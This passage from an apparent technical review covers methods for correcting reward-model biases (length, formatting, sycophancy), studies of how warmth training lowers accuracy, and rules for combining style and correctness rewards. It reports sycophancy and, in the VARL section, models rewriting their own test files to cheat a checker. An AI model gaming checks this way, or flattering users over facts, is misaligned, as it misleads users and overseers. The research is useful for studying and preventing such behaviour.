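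Sycophancy was hard to correct with this method. When researchers took questions that a reward model could judge correctly and added a wrong answer suggested by the user, the reward models favored the user's answer 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

Fein and colleagues also found that rewards depended on which language model a text resembled. They measured how much more probable a text was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the text's reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in magnitude but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. A reward model with this bias can push a policy toward another model's writing habits, even if nobody intended to reward them.

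### Fixing individual neurons

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) presents CIRM, a method that edits individual neurons instead of a direction spread across many. It covers five features: length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text.

The program first runs 500 benchmark examples through the reward model and measures how closely each neuron's activation follows each feature. It picks the neurons with the strongest positive and negative correlations, which make up less than 2% of the total. When the reward model later scores a response, the program replaces the activations of those neurons with their median values, $m^*$. The comparison between responses $x_1$ and $x_2$ becomes

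$$r(x_1, m^*) - r(x_2, m^*)$$

Since $m^*$ is the same for both responses, those neurons can no longer directly favor one over the other.

The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench. The more elaborate answer is the better one in the Easy part and the worse one in the Hard part. GRM and FsfairX are open reward models. The length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each character, and the length regression estimates the typical reward at each length and subtracts it.

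| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM | Length regression | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| GRM | CIRM | 86.2% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX | Length regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
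| FsfairX | CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The length regression raised FsfairX's accuracy on the Hard part from 49.8% to 80.1% but lowered it on the Easy part from 88.4% to 59.6%, leaving overall accuracy the same. The correction had mostly replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones, so accuracy on hard cases alone is misleading.

CIRM largely avoided this trade-off but changed little. On RewardBench, it raised GRM's score from 88.96% to 89.13% and FsfairX's from 86.68% to 86.80%. The simple length penalty did at least as well overall on both benchmarks.

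The evidence for CIRM is somewhat better when it is used to label preference data. Shinoda and colleagues had reward models label responses, then trained Llama 3 8B on the labels with DPO. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with one of its own, CIRM raised the win rate from 47.5% to 50.1% when GRM was the labeller. A 70-billion-parameter reward model, about 35 times the size of GRM, led to 49.6%. But when they trained Gemma 2 9B instead, CIRM slightly lowered the win rate with GRM, from 57.2% to 56.6%.

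### Choosing corrections for each dataset

CIRM and the direction method apply the same edits to every dataset. BiasReducer (Liu, Miao and colleagues, *BIASREDUCER*, September 2026) chooses edits from a bank according to what affects the scores in a new dataset. The bank covers features such as length, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji.

BiasReducer first trains an encoder to represent each named feature with one number. For length, the encoder learns from measured differences in word count and from responses that a language model lengthened or shortened. BiasReducer then finds the direction $C_a$ in which the reward model's activations vary with feature $a$.

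Next, it edits the weights $w_r$ of the reward model's last layer:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_r - \lambda\,(w_r \cdot u_a)\,u_a$$

Here $u_a$ is $C_a$ scaled to length 1, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the edit. The published formula includes a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. If $w_r = (2, 1)$ and $C_a = (1, 0)$, an edit with $\lambda = 0.5$ gives $(1, 1)$, which halves the weight along the feature's direction and leaves the other weight unchanged. For each feature, the program picks the $\lambda$ that changes scores the most without reducing accuracy on ordinary preference data by more than a set amount.

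For a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the features twice, first by how strongly the original rewards vary with them and then by how much each edit would change the rewards. It adds the two ranks and applies the edits with the best totals, up to four in the standard version. This step uses responses and scores but no human labels.

Liu and colleagues compared BiasReducer with two methods that retrain the reward model. The first, based on an earlier method called RRM, adds responses written for other prompts and labels them as losing, even when they are well formatted. The second uses response pairs with deliberately altered features. The table shows average accuracy for five reward models.

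| Benchmark | Original | RRM | Altered pairs | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Hard part | 52.5% | 56.8% | 54.5% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 37.0% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 70.5% | 73.9% |

The improvements are much larger than CIRM's, but these benchmarks focus on cases where style misleads the reward model. The length regression also did very well on the Hard part of RM-Bench but failed on the Easy part. BiasReducer limits how much accuracy can be lost, which gives some protection against a similar failure. Even after correction, the models were right only about half the time on Arena-StyleConflict, which Liu and colleagues built from human votes that conflict with style.

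The researchers also used GRPO to train two policies, each with the original and edited versions of one reward model. For Qwen3-4B, the original reward model increased average response length from 274 words to 331, and the edited one increased it only to 285. Claude Sonnet 5 rated response quality 4.53 out of 10 with the edited reward and 4.29 with the original. For Llama 3.2 3B, quality was nearly the same with either reward, but the edited one produced shorter and less sycophantic responses. These results are better evidence than the benchmarks, although they cover only one reward model and rely on an LLM judge.

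All of these methods need someone to name the features first, so, like a fixed list of verbal tics, they can miss new habits.

### When removing one cue strengthens another

Removing a feature from the reward can change other features of the policy's text. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes cases where a correction reduces one bias but the policy then exploits a different, correlated cue.

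Suppose a reward model gives a bonus of $c_1$ for each standard deviation of length and $c_2$ for each standard deviation of confident tone. In the starting policy's responses, the two features have a correlation of $\rho$. If both follow a normal distribution, training to the optimum with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ changes their averages by

$$\text{length: } \frac{c_1 + \rho c_2}{\beta} \qquad \text{confident tone: } \frac{c_2 + \rho c_1}{\beta}$$

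Let both bonuses and $\beta$ be 0.2. Let $\rho$ be −0.5, since hedges add words, so longer responses tend to sound less confident. The designer then removes the length bonus by setting $c_1$ to zero. The table shows the changes from the starting policy, in standard deviations.

| Reward | Length | Confident tone |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for both | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Bonus for confident tone only | −0.5 | +1.0 |

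Removing the length bonus doubled the effect of the bonus for confident tone, even though the confidence bonus itself did not change. The length bonus had held confidence down by encouraging longer responses with more hedges. If length also has a correlation of 0.3 with accuracy, removing the length bonus lowers average accuracy by 0.3 standard deviations. If length and confidence had been positively correlated, removing the length bonus would have reduced confidence instead.

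Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty by training Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and an open reward model, subtracting $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times. Stated confidence is the average probability the model gave when asked how likely its answer was to be right.

| Measure | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
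| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 61% | 61% | 62% |

With the strongest penalty, the model became more confident and less accurate on open questions. Without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed close to their values before training, so the penalty caused the change. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

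The evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence that one cue replaced another. Accuracy fell by 15 points, although with four runs the 95% interval for final accuracy is wide, from 29% to 52%. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, and it isn't the same as confident tone. The penalty may have reduced accuracy in some other way and raised confidence as a minor side effect.

Fein and colleagues had also found that this reward model already penalized verbosity, so the length penalty added to an existing bias. Shinoda and colleagues' results contain a small hint of substitution too. When they labeled data using GRM with a length penalty, the Gemma model trained on that data wrote shorter answers but used 0.66 exclamation marks per response instead of 0.50.

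Response length can also be linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to people on Reddit whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A reward for brevity could therefore encourage sycophancy in such conversations, though it didn't measurably do so in the training experiment.

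A standard benchmark can't detect substitution because it scores a fixed set of responses, while the outcome of training depends on correlations in the text the policy writes. In the worked example, if length and confidence were uncorrelated in the starting policy's responses, removing the length bonus wouldn't affect confidence. The reward model and its benchmark score would be the same with or without that correlation. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this result, even for a benchmark that includes the true quality of every response.

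They found a related problem with the length regression. Across five reward models, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037. Those correlations pool responses to different prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, the four newest models favored shorter ones after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so it would train the policy to write shorter responses.

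### When readers value the cue

Some of these features deserve a reward because readers like them. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people overwhelmingly chose structured answers, and the reward models' scores mostly matched their choices. Treating that preference as a bias would make the reward models worse. But crowd workers made those judgments on single questions, so this doesn't show that people want lists in an essay or a conversation.

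A preference for length is harder to classify as unintended. People usually rejected longer versions that added little information, but longer answers tend to win on Arena, even after its style control adjusts for formatting. Any correction based on length alone that rewards useful detail also rewards padding.

A correction that removes too much is called overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two causes. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker one would help, or the cue may carry real information about quality, in which case even a weak correction does harm. To find out which, a designer can apply a fraction of the correction:

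$$R_c = R - c\,g\,\phi$$

Here $\phi$ is the feature, $g$ is how strongly the reward depends on it, and $c$ runs from 0 to 1. The designer trains a policy with each $c$ and compares its true quality with that of a policy trained without the correction. If the full correction ($c = 1$) harms quality but $c = 0.5$ improves it, the full correction was too strong. If no value helps, the reward model should keep using the feature. The test requires a trusted measure of quality, such as known answers or careful human ratings, because the reward model's own score can't show whether true quality improved.

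Overcorrection can also affect the text a policy writes. After DPO with length-penalized labels, Gemma's answers were about 10% shorter than before. A designer who wanted only to stop responses from growing would have made them too short.

### Adding a deliberate style reward

A helpfulness reward already favors some styles before a designer adds a style reward to it. A bonus for plain wording may only cancel a hidden preference for jargon, and a bonus for brevity may add to an existing penalty on length. Pairs of responses that differ in one feature, like those in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, can reveal these preferences before training starts.

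The new reward will also affect correlated features, for the same reason that removing a bonus does. Suppose direct wording has a correlation of 0.4 with confident tone. With $\beta = 0.2$, a bonus of 0.1 for direct wording raises average confidence by $0.4 \times 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.2$ standard deviations, even if the reward has no term for confidence. As a result, the policy may drop hedges that readers need.

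Designers have to measure the text the policy writes after training to catch such effects. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness, and repeating the test with a second starting model from a different family. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.

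## What training for warmth does to accuracy

Changing a model's style can also affect whether its answers are right. The best-known evidence concerns warmth, the degree to which wording leads readers to infer friendliness and good intent. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) trained five language models to sound warmer, and all five then made more factual errors. The study used SFT on rewritten replies instead of a reward, so it is only indirect evidence about style rewards.

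### Making five models warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues take their definition of warmth from social psychology, where it covers judgments about whether someone intends to help or harm. They expected warmth to conflict with accuracy because people who want to seem warm often soften bad news or avoid contradicting others. A model that learns warm phrasing from human text might also learn these habits.

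For training data, the researchers took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 publicly shared conversations. GPT-4o rewrote each reply as if it came from the user's closest friend. The researchers told it to express empathy, reassure the user, validate their feelings, write informally and use the word "we", but to leave the facts unchanged. They checked 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals.

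They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o on the warm replies. Scores on SocioT's warmth measure rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the models at that point. Human raters also found the fine-tuned models' replies warmer.

The original and warm models then answered questions from four sets. The last column shows how much warmth training raised the average error rate, in percentage points.

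| Question set | Subject | Questions | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 500 | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 500 | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 125 | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 500 | 4.9 |

The models answered in free text. Each question came in 18 versions, most of which added a statement about the user's mood, their relationship with the model or how much was at stake. In half of the versions, the user also stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

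GPT-4o graded each reply against the correct answer and a known wrong one, and accepted the reply if any part of it gave correct information. Under this lenient rule, a warm reply didn't lose marks for adding sympathy to a correct answer. On a sample of 235 replies, GPT-4o agreed with one human grader 90% of the time and with another 86% of the time, while the two humans agreed with each other 96% of the time.

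### Where "10 to 30 points" comes from

Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. This figure comes from a logistic regression that controls for the model and the question set. In the regression, warmth training multiplies the odds of an error by $e^{0.4266} \approx 1.53$. An error rate of 20% would then rise to about 28%, and one of 5% to about 7.5%.

The accuracy gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. It was about 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

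The paper's abstract nevertheless gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* repeats the range as a general finding. It also gives the example of a question about whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model answered that he killed himself in Berlin, while the warm one said that many people believe he escaped and that declassified documents support the idea.

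The range applies only to particular combinations of model and message. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, lists results for each combination. The table shows the percentage points of accuracy each model lost, averaged over the four question sets.

| Model | Question alone | With sadness | With false belief | With both |
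|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Average | 6.8 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 |

About a third of the 90 combinations of model and message type lost 10 points or more, and most of those involve Mistral Small or Qwen 32B. GPT-4o, the most accurate model in the study, typically lost between 2 and 8 points. The headline range therefore describes the worst third of the results, and 7 points is a better summary for ordinary questions. Sadness widened the gap for Qwen and both Llama models but narrowed it for Mistral Small and GPT-4o.

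The 11-point gap for false beliefs includes more than sycophancy. It covers every message with a false belief, including sad and angry ones, and the warm models were already less accurate when the user stated no belief. To isolate sycophancy, one can measure how much accuracy each model lost when the false belief was added to the same question. The original models lost 4.9 points on average and the warm ones 6.7. In sad messages, the losses were 5.0 and 8.3 points. So warmth training did make the models more sycophantic, but only by 2 to 3 points in these cases. The rest of the gap was a loss of accuracy that didn't depend on the user being wrong.

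### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scores hardly changed, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. General damage is therefore an unlikely explanation for the other four models' loss of accuracy, but a plausible one for Llama 8B's. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, so the training hadn't simply weakened their safeguards.

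Response length explains little of the increase in errors. The warm replies averaged 734 characters and the original ones 877, and each extra 100 characters was associated with 0.32 points fewer errors, so the 143-character difference accounts for less than half a point. After adjusting for length, the estimated effect of warmth training was still a 6.99-point increase in errors.

Refusals could also distort the comparison, because the researchers left them out of the scores for every dataset except Disinfo. Llama 70B refused 633 of its 14,000 MedQA prompts before warmth training and only 50 afterward, so the warm version was scored on questions that the original had refused. But GPT-4o also lost accuracy, even though its refusals barely changed, from 40 to 35.

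In the most informative control, the researchers trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o for a cold style, using the same conversations but with direct, concise and emotionally neutral replies. Across conditions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below. For these three models, this rules out that any fine-tuning on these conversations would have done as much harm as training for warmth.

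The cold control also makes it less likely that the warm models made more mistakes because GPT-4o had dropped or garbled facts while making the replies warmer. Ibrahim and colleagues describe making the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so the cold models learned from whatever content had survived the first rewrite, and they stayed accurate.

However, the researchers made no cold versions of Llama 8B or Mistral Small, and they trained the cold GPT-4o at a lower learning rate than the warm one, so it may have changed less. Training on direct, information-focused replies could also improve accuracy by itself, and Llama 70B's accuracy on plain questions did rise by 7 points after cold training. Comparing warm models with cold ones would then exaggerate the harm from warmth.

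In the last control, a system prompt, a set of instructions the model reads before the conversation starts, told the model to be warm. Qwen 32B's accuracy fell 4.1 points on plain questions and 9.3 when the user stated a false belief. Llama 70B's accuracy rose 4.4 points on plain questions but fell 3.7 when the user was both sad and mistaken. Warmth can therefore reduce accuracy even when the model hasn't been trained for it, but it doesn't always do so.

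None of the controls can show which part of warmth lowers accuracy. The rewritten replies were more casual and also offered more reassurance and validation. A model that learns to validate feelings might also validate claims, while contractions and informal wording might be harmless. Separating these effects would require training one model on casual wording alone and another on validation alone.

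### A reply with a neutral control

A cold model shows the effect of training style in the opposite direction. A neutral model, trained on the same conversations with their original replies, also helps measure what warmth adds. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison and concluded that warmth is not the root cause of the loss of accuracy.

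The researchers rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and made three versions of it. One kept the original replies, and another made them all warm. The third, "adaptive" version matched the tone to the request, with direct replies to factual questions, firm ones to mistaken claims, professional ones on medical or legal matters, and warm ones to people seeking support. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on each version. The table shows the average change in score for the three models, in percentage points. The Disinfo questions come from MASK, which tests whether a model asked to promote a falsehood contradicts the answers it gives without that pressure.

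| Test | Original replies | Warm replies | Adaptive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −7 | −6 | −5 |
| TriviaQA | −7 | −7 | −8 |
| MedQA | −5 | −5 | −4 |
| GSM8K | −13 | −8 | −6 |
| MASK | −3 | +5 | +20 |

Training on the original replies harmed accuracy as much as training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the long, mixed conversations in the training data and the short factual questions in the tests. For models of this size, much of the accuracy loss attributed to warmth could come from the fine-tuning itself.

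This doesn't refute the Nature study, because the tests were different. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, and Ibrahim and colleagues had also found little loss of accuracy on multiple-choice questions. On TriviaQA, Shi and colleagues required an exact match, which can mark a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it differently. They also didn't add false beliefs to factual questions. Their sycophancy test used opinion questions on which the models already agreed with the user about 95% of the time, so warmth could not raise that rate much.

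The two studies also tested models of different sizes. Shi and colleagues ran their neutral control on small models, while the smallest model with a cold control had 32 billion parameters. Both studies could be right if fine-tuning on almost any chat data harms small models and warmth specifically harms larger ones. To find out, someone would have to train one copy of a large model on the original replies and another on the warm replies, then test both in free conversation with mistaken users.

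Shi and colleagues' results also provide some evidence against making every reply warm. They trained warm and adaptive versions of each model on two datasets, and the warm version scored lower on MASK in all six comparisons, by 3 to 29 points. Both versions' training data used the same user messages, so the difference probably comes from the tone of the replies, although the adaptive data also included examples of firmly correcting a user.

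### Keeping warmth without the loss

The second dataset, meant to avoid the harm to accuracy, contained 4,803 examples on subjects close to those in the tests, including medicine, mathematics and emotional support. After training on its warm version, no model lost more than 3 points on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA or MedQA. But the models became only slightly warmer. On CounselBench, which rates the empathy of replies to mental-health questions from 1 to 5, Llama 8B's score rose by 0.14, compared with 0.81 after training on the warm conversations. The smaller loss of accuracy may be partly due to the smaller gain in warmth.

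Prompting for warmth shows a similar trade-off. Shi and colleagues gave Llama 8B several system prompts, and the table compares two of them with a plain baseline. The "Accuracy first" prompt instructed the model to be warm where appropriate but to put correctness first. "Warm throughout" was the prompt from the Nature study.

| System prompt | CounselBench | TruthfulQA | MedQA | MASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
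| Baseline | 3.47 | 74% | 55% | 50% |
| Accuracy first | 3.78 | 80% | 59% | 85% |
| Warm throughout | 4.67 | 58% | 43% | 38% |

Accuracy improved with a little warmth, probably because the prompt also told the model not to agree with wrong claims, but it fell sharply with a lot of warmth, even on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o mini lost far less accuracy under the same warm prompt, about 1 point on TruthfulQA and 2 on MedQA.

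Another approach is to change the conversations the model learns from. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) rewrote users' messages to be blunt and skeptical and paired them with warm, calming replies. Four models trained on these pairs became warmer and produced fewer harmful responses than the originals. The study was mainly about safety, and MMLU scores fell modestly, so it doesn't show that the method protects accuracy.

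Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two approaches that they did not test. The first is to train on examples of warm disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. The second is to reward warmth and accuracy together, which a developer could do by counting the warmth score only when the answer is correct.

### When the training uses a reward

Shi and colleagues also trained one model, Qwen2.5 7B, with an empathy reward. An LLM judge rated how well the model understood the user's situation, how warmly it responded and whether it met the user's unspoken needs. The empathy score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one low rating reduced it more than it would an ordinary average. Smaller terms in the reward covered length and general quality.

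After 500 steps of GRPO, the model's CounselBench rating rose from 3.59 to 3.92. Its score fell from 35% to 29% on TriviaQA and from 26% to 20% on MASK, but it hardly changed on TruthfulQA, MedQA or GSM8K. This is weak evidence that training for warmth lowers accuracy, because there was only one run and no neutral reward for comparison, the fall on MASK amounts to about eight questions, and TriviaQA again required an exact match.

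A second case is Echo-N1, the companion chatbot that Zhang and colleagues trained with rewards for empathy and human-likeness. The table shows its scores at each stage.

| Test | Before training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese factual questions | 44.0% | 42.7% | 42.6% |
| The team's "IQ" test | 45.5% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
| Instruction following | 79.0% | 81.3% | 82.6% |

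The "IQ" test measures reasoning within a conversation. The model reads 15 rounds of dialogue, then has to keep track of who said what and when, stay in character and apply common sense. Nearly all the loss on both the factual questions and the "IQ" test came from SFT. Reinforcement learning did not change factual accuracy, but it recovered about a third of the loss on the "IQ" test. That recovery may be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with a test of 55 questions, in which case the gain was only three correct answers.

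Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss from SFT to their data, which contained far more role-play than the companion-style conversations they were aiming for. This explanation, which resembles Shi and colleagues', means the loss isn't clear evidence that human-like style harms accuracy. The style rewards didn't measurably reduce factual knowledge, but the team didn't test how the chatbot answered users who stated false beliefs.

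The most favorable result for human-likeness training also comes from benchmarks. Çalık and Akkus report that their three models' average scores on six benchmarks fell by only 0.2 to 1.2 points. Nearly all of that drop came from worse instruction following. Excluding instruction following, the averages changed by between −0.02 and +1.07 points. They had also limited how much training could change the models, to protect such abilities. But Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models also did well on standard benchmarks and still gave wrong answers in conversation, so a good benchmark average can't rule out such errors.

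### Which style changes carry a cost

The evidence that warmth training lowers accuracy is strongest for a manner that is warm in every reply and includes reassurance and validation. In the three models that had both warm and cold versions, warmth training lowered accuracy on plain questions by 4 to 10 points, while cold training lowered it little or not at all. Maiya and colleagues' loving character fits this pattern, lowering one model's TruthfulQA score by 7 points. The size of the effect in current products is unknown, because all the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier and large developers use more elaborate training than a single round of SFT.

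Training for human-likeness on data like Çalık and Akkus's has been shown to make models worse at following instructions, though Echo-N1 improved on the same kind of test. Neither project found a clear loss of factual knowledge. Making a model's tone less human-like seems safe so far, since the cold models stayed accurate and DumT's overall benchmark score didn't fall. None of these studies tested removing verbal tics or using casual wording without reassurance, so they provide no evidence that either makes a model less accurate.

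A developer who rewards warmth can't rely on multiple-choice benchmarks to detect the harm to accuracy. OpenAI's automated evaluations similarly failed to flag the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The test needs to include free-text answers to users who are sad, mistaken or both, and to compare the model with a neutral version trained on the same data.

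## Combining a style reward with accuracy and helpfulness

A developer who wants warmer or more natural prose that is still accurate has to reward both qualities. The training algorithm needs a single number for each response, and the rule for combining the scores determines whether a well-worded wrong answer can receive a higher reward than a clumsy right one.

Suppose a policy answers the same question four times. A program checks whether each answer is right, and a judge scores its style from 0 to 1.

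| Answer | Correctness, $c$ | Style, $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 0.95 |
| D | 0 | 0.3 |

Since GRPO reinforces answers that score above the group's mean, a good rule should score A and B above that mean and C and D below it.

### Weighted sums

The simplest rule adds the scores, with a weight $w$ on style:

$$R = c + w s$$

With $w = 2$, the four answers earn 1.4, 2.2, 1.9 and 0.6, and the mean is 1.525. Training therefore reinforces C, which is wrong, and discourages A, which is right. At this weight, an extra half point of style makes up for a wrong answer.

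A smaller weight solves the problem for this group. C falls below the mean once $w$ is under about 1.14, and if $w$ is below 1, no wrong answer can outscore a right one. But if all four answers are wrong, training still reinforces the best-worded one, however small $w$ is, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels $w$. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives this cancellation.

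Weights also have less effect than a developer might expect when one reward is much easier to earn than the other. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. On competition problems from AIME, cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly reduced the pressure to be brief. Avoiding em dashes is also much easier than solving competition problems, so a style reward could similarly dominate an accuracy reward.

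### A penalty recalculated for each group

One fixed weight can't suit every group, because the weight needed to push C below the mean depends on the other answers. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLMR*, recalculate it each time. Their subject is creative writing, where a user may set requirements such as a word limit. A reward model scores the writing, and a language model checks the requirements. Each response that breaks a requirement then loses a penalty of at least

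$$\delta = \frac{n\, r_{\max}^{\text{vio}} + n\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n - k}$$

where $n$ is the number of responses, $k$ is how many break a requirement, $r_{\max}^{\text{vio}}$ is the best writing score among those, and $\gamma$ is how far below the mean they must end up. In the paper's example, three responses have writing scores that total 19, and the one that breaks a requirement scored 8. With $\gamma = 1$, the penalty is $(24 + 3 - 19)/2 = 4$. The offending response drops to 4 and the mean drops to 5, so its advantage is negative however good the writing is.

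The same formula works for the four answers if a wrong answer counts as a broken requirement. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the penalty is 1.075. C drops to −0.125, just below the new mean of −0.025, while A is now well above it. C still scores higher than D, so the policy learns something about style even from its wrong answers. The formula fails if every response breaks a requirement, because $n - k$ is then zero, and the training program discards such groups.

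The table shows results for Qwen2.5-32B. WriteEval measures how often an LLM judge preferred the model's text to a reference response, which human experts had picked from the responses of six strong models. The other two benchmarks measure instruction following.

| Reward | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.9% | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing quality only | 8.0% | 68.4% | 80.4% |
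| Requirements only | 1.2% | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Average of the two | 6.4% | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 11.6% | 79.0% | 86.7% |

Rewarding only writing quality made the model worse at following instructions, and rewarding only the requirements made the writing worse. RLMR beat a simple average of the two rewards on all three tests. Some of its advantage came from discarding uninformative groups, since its WriteEval score was 9.3% without that step. Human experts also preferred RLMR's texts, with a win rate of 72.75%. Liao and colleagues didn't test whether the method protects truthfulness, which is different from meeting a requirement such as a word limit.

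### Gates

A gated reward multiplies the two scores, so that style counts only if the answer is right:

$$R = c \cdot s$$

The four answers now earn 0.2, 0.6, 0 and 0. C gets nothing for its polish, but A's reward equals the mean of 0.2, so A gains nothing for being right. This rule gives no credit for style in a wrong answer and almost no credit for correctness in a badly worded one.

Fixed credit for a right answer repairs this. *StructReward* (2026), which concerns reasoning about images, gives a weight of 0.25 to correctness and 0.75 to a gated score for the reasoning steps. With style in place of the reasoning score, and leaving out two small terms, the formula is

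$$R = 0.25\,c + 0.75\,c\,s$$

The answers earn 0.4, 0.7, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.275, so both right answers gain and both wrong ones lose.

Even with a gate, a policy can earn more reward by giving up accuracy for style, because the average reward is the share of right answers multiplied by their average style score. A policy that is right 90% of the time with an average style score of 0.5 earns 0.45, while one that is right 70% of the time with a score of 0.7 earns 0.49. This trade-off could arise if the preferred wording made mistakes more likely, for instance by leaving out intermediate steps. With the fixed credit, the more accurate policy earns slightly more, 0.56 compared with 0.54.

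It also matters which scores the gate covers. The reward for *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a language model for Cantonese, is

$$R = m_{\text{lang}}\; g_{\text{fmt}}\,(0.5\, r_t + 0.5\, \bar r_a)$$

Here $g_{\text{fmt}}$ is 0 if the response has the wrong format, $m_{\text{lang}}$ reduces the reward if the response is in the wrong language or script, $r_t$ scores the task, and $\bar r_a$ averages three scores for length and signs of step-by-step reasoning. High scores elsewhere can't make up for the wrong format, but a wrong answer with full marks on those three scores earns 0.5, the same as a right answer with zero on all three.

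### Multiplying and adding in VARL

Damani and colleagues use such a gate in VARL, where the discriminator's score $D$ counts only if the response passes the check. They compared this with adding the two rewards and found little difference for bug fixes. With both methods, the discriminator's score steered the policy toward small edits, which look human.

The choice mattered much more on an arithmetic task where the model could cheat the checker. The task is to combine three or four integers to reach a target. The model submits both its solution and the file that tests it, so it can pass by rewriting the test. The scores below are invented to show the incentives.

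| Submission | Passes its own test | $D$ | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and right | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Honest but wrong | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Rewritten test | 1 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.02 |

Adding the discriminator's score to the checker's reward gives cheating twice the reward of an honest failure, so a policy that usually gets the sum wrong has a strong incentive to cheat. Multiplying them gives cheating almost no reward once the discriminator recognizes it, so in this task the discriminator's score helps guard against the checker's faults.

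VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, and the model cheated about 1% of the time. Cheating rose briefly around step 30, then fell close to zero, probably because the discriminator had learned to detect it. Models trained with SFT and then on the checker's reward cheated more than 96% of the time at all three KL penalty strengths. Those models had no discriminator, so the comparison shows the value of having one but doesn't measure the difference between adding and multiplying rewards. Damani and colleagues do report that adding also did worse on this task. OpenAI's o4-mini generated the reference solutions, and a tenth of them cheated, so the experiment tests imitation of mostly good examples rather than of human writing.

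### When a gate rarely opens

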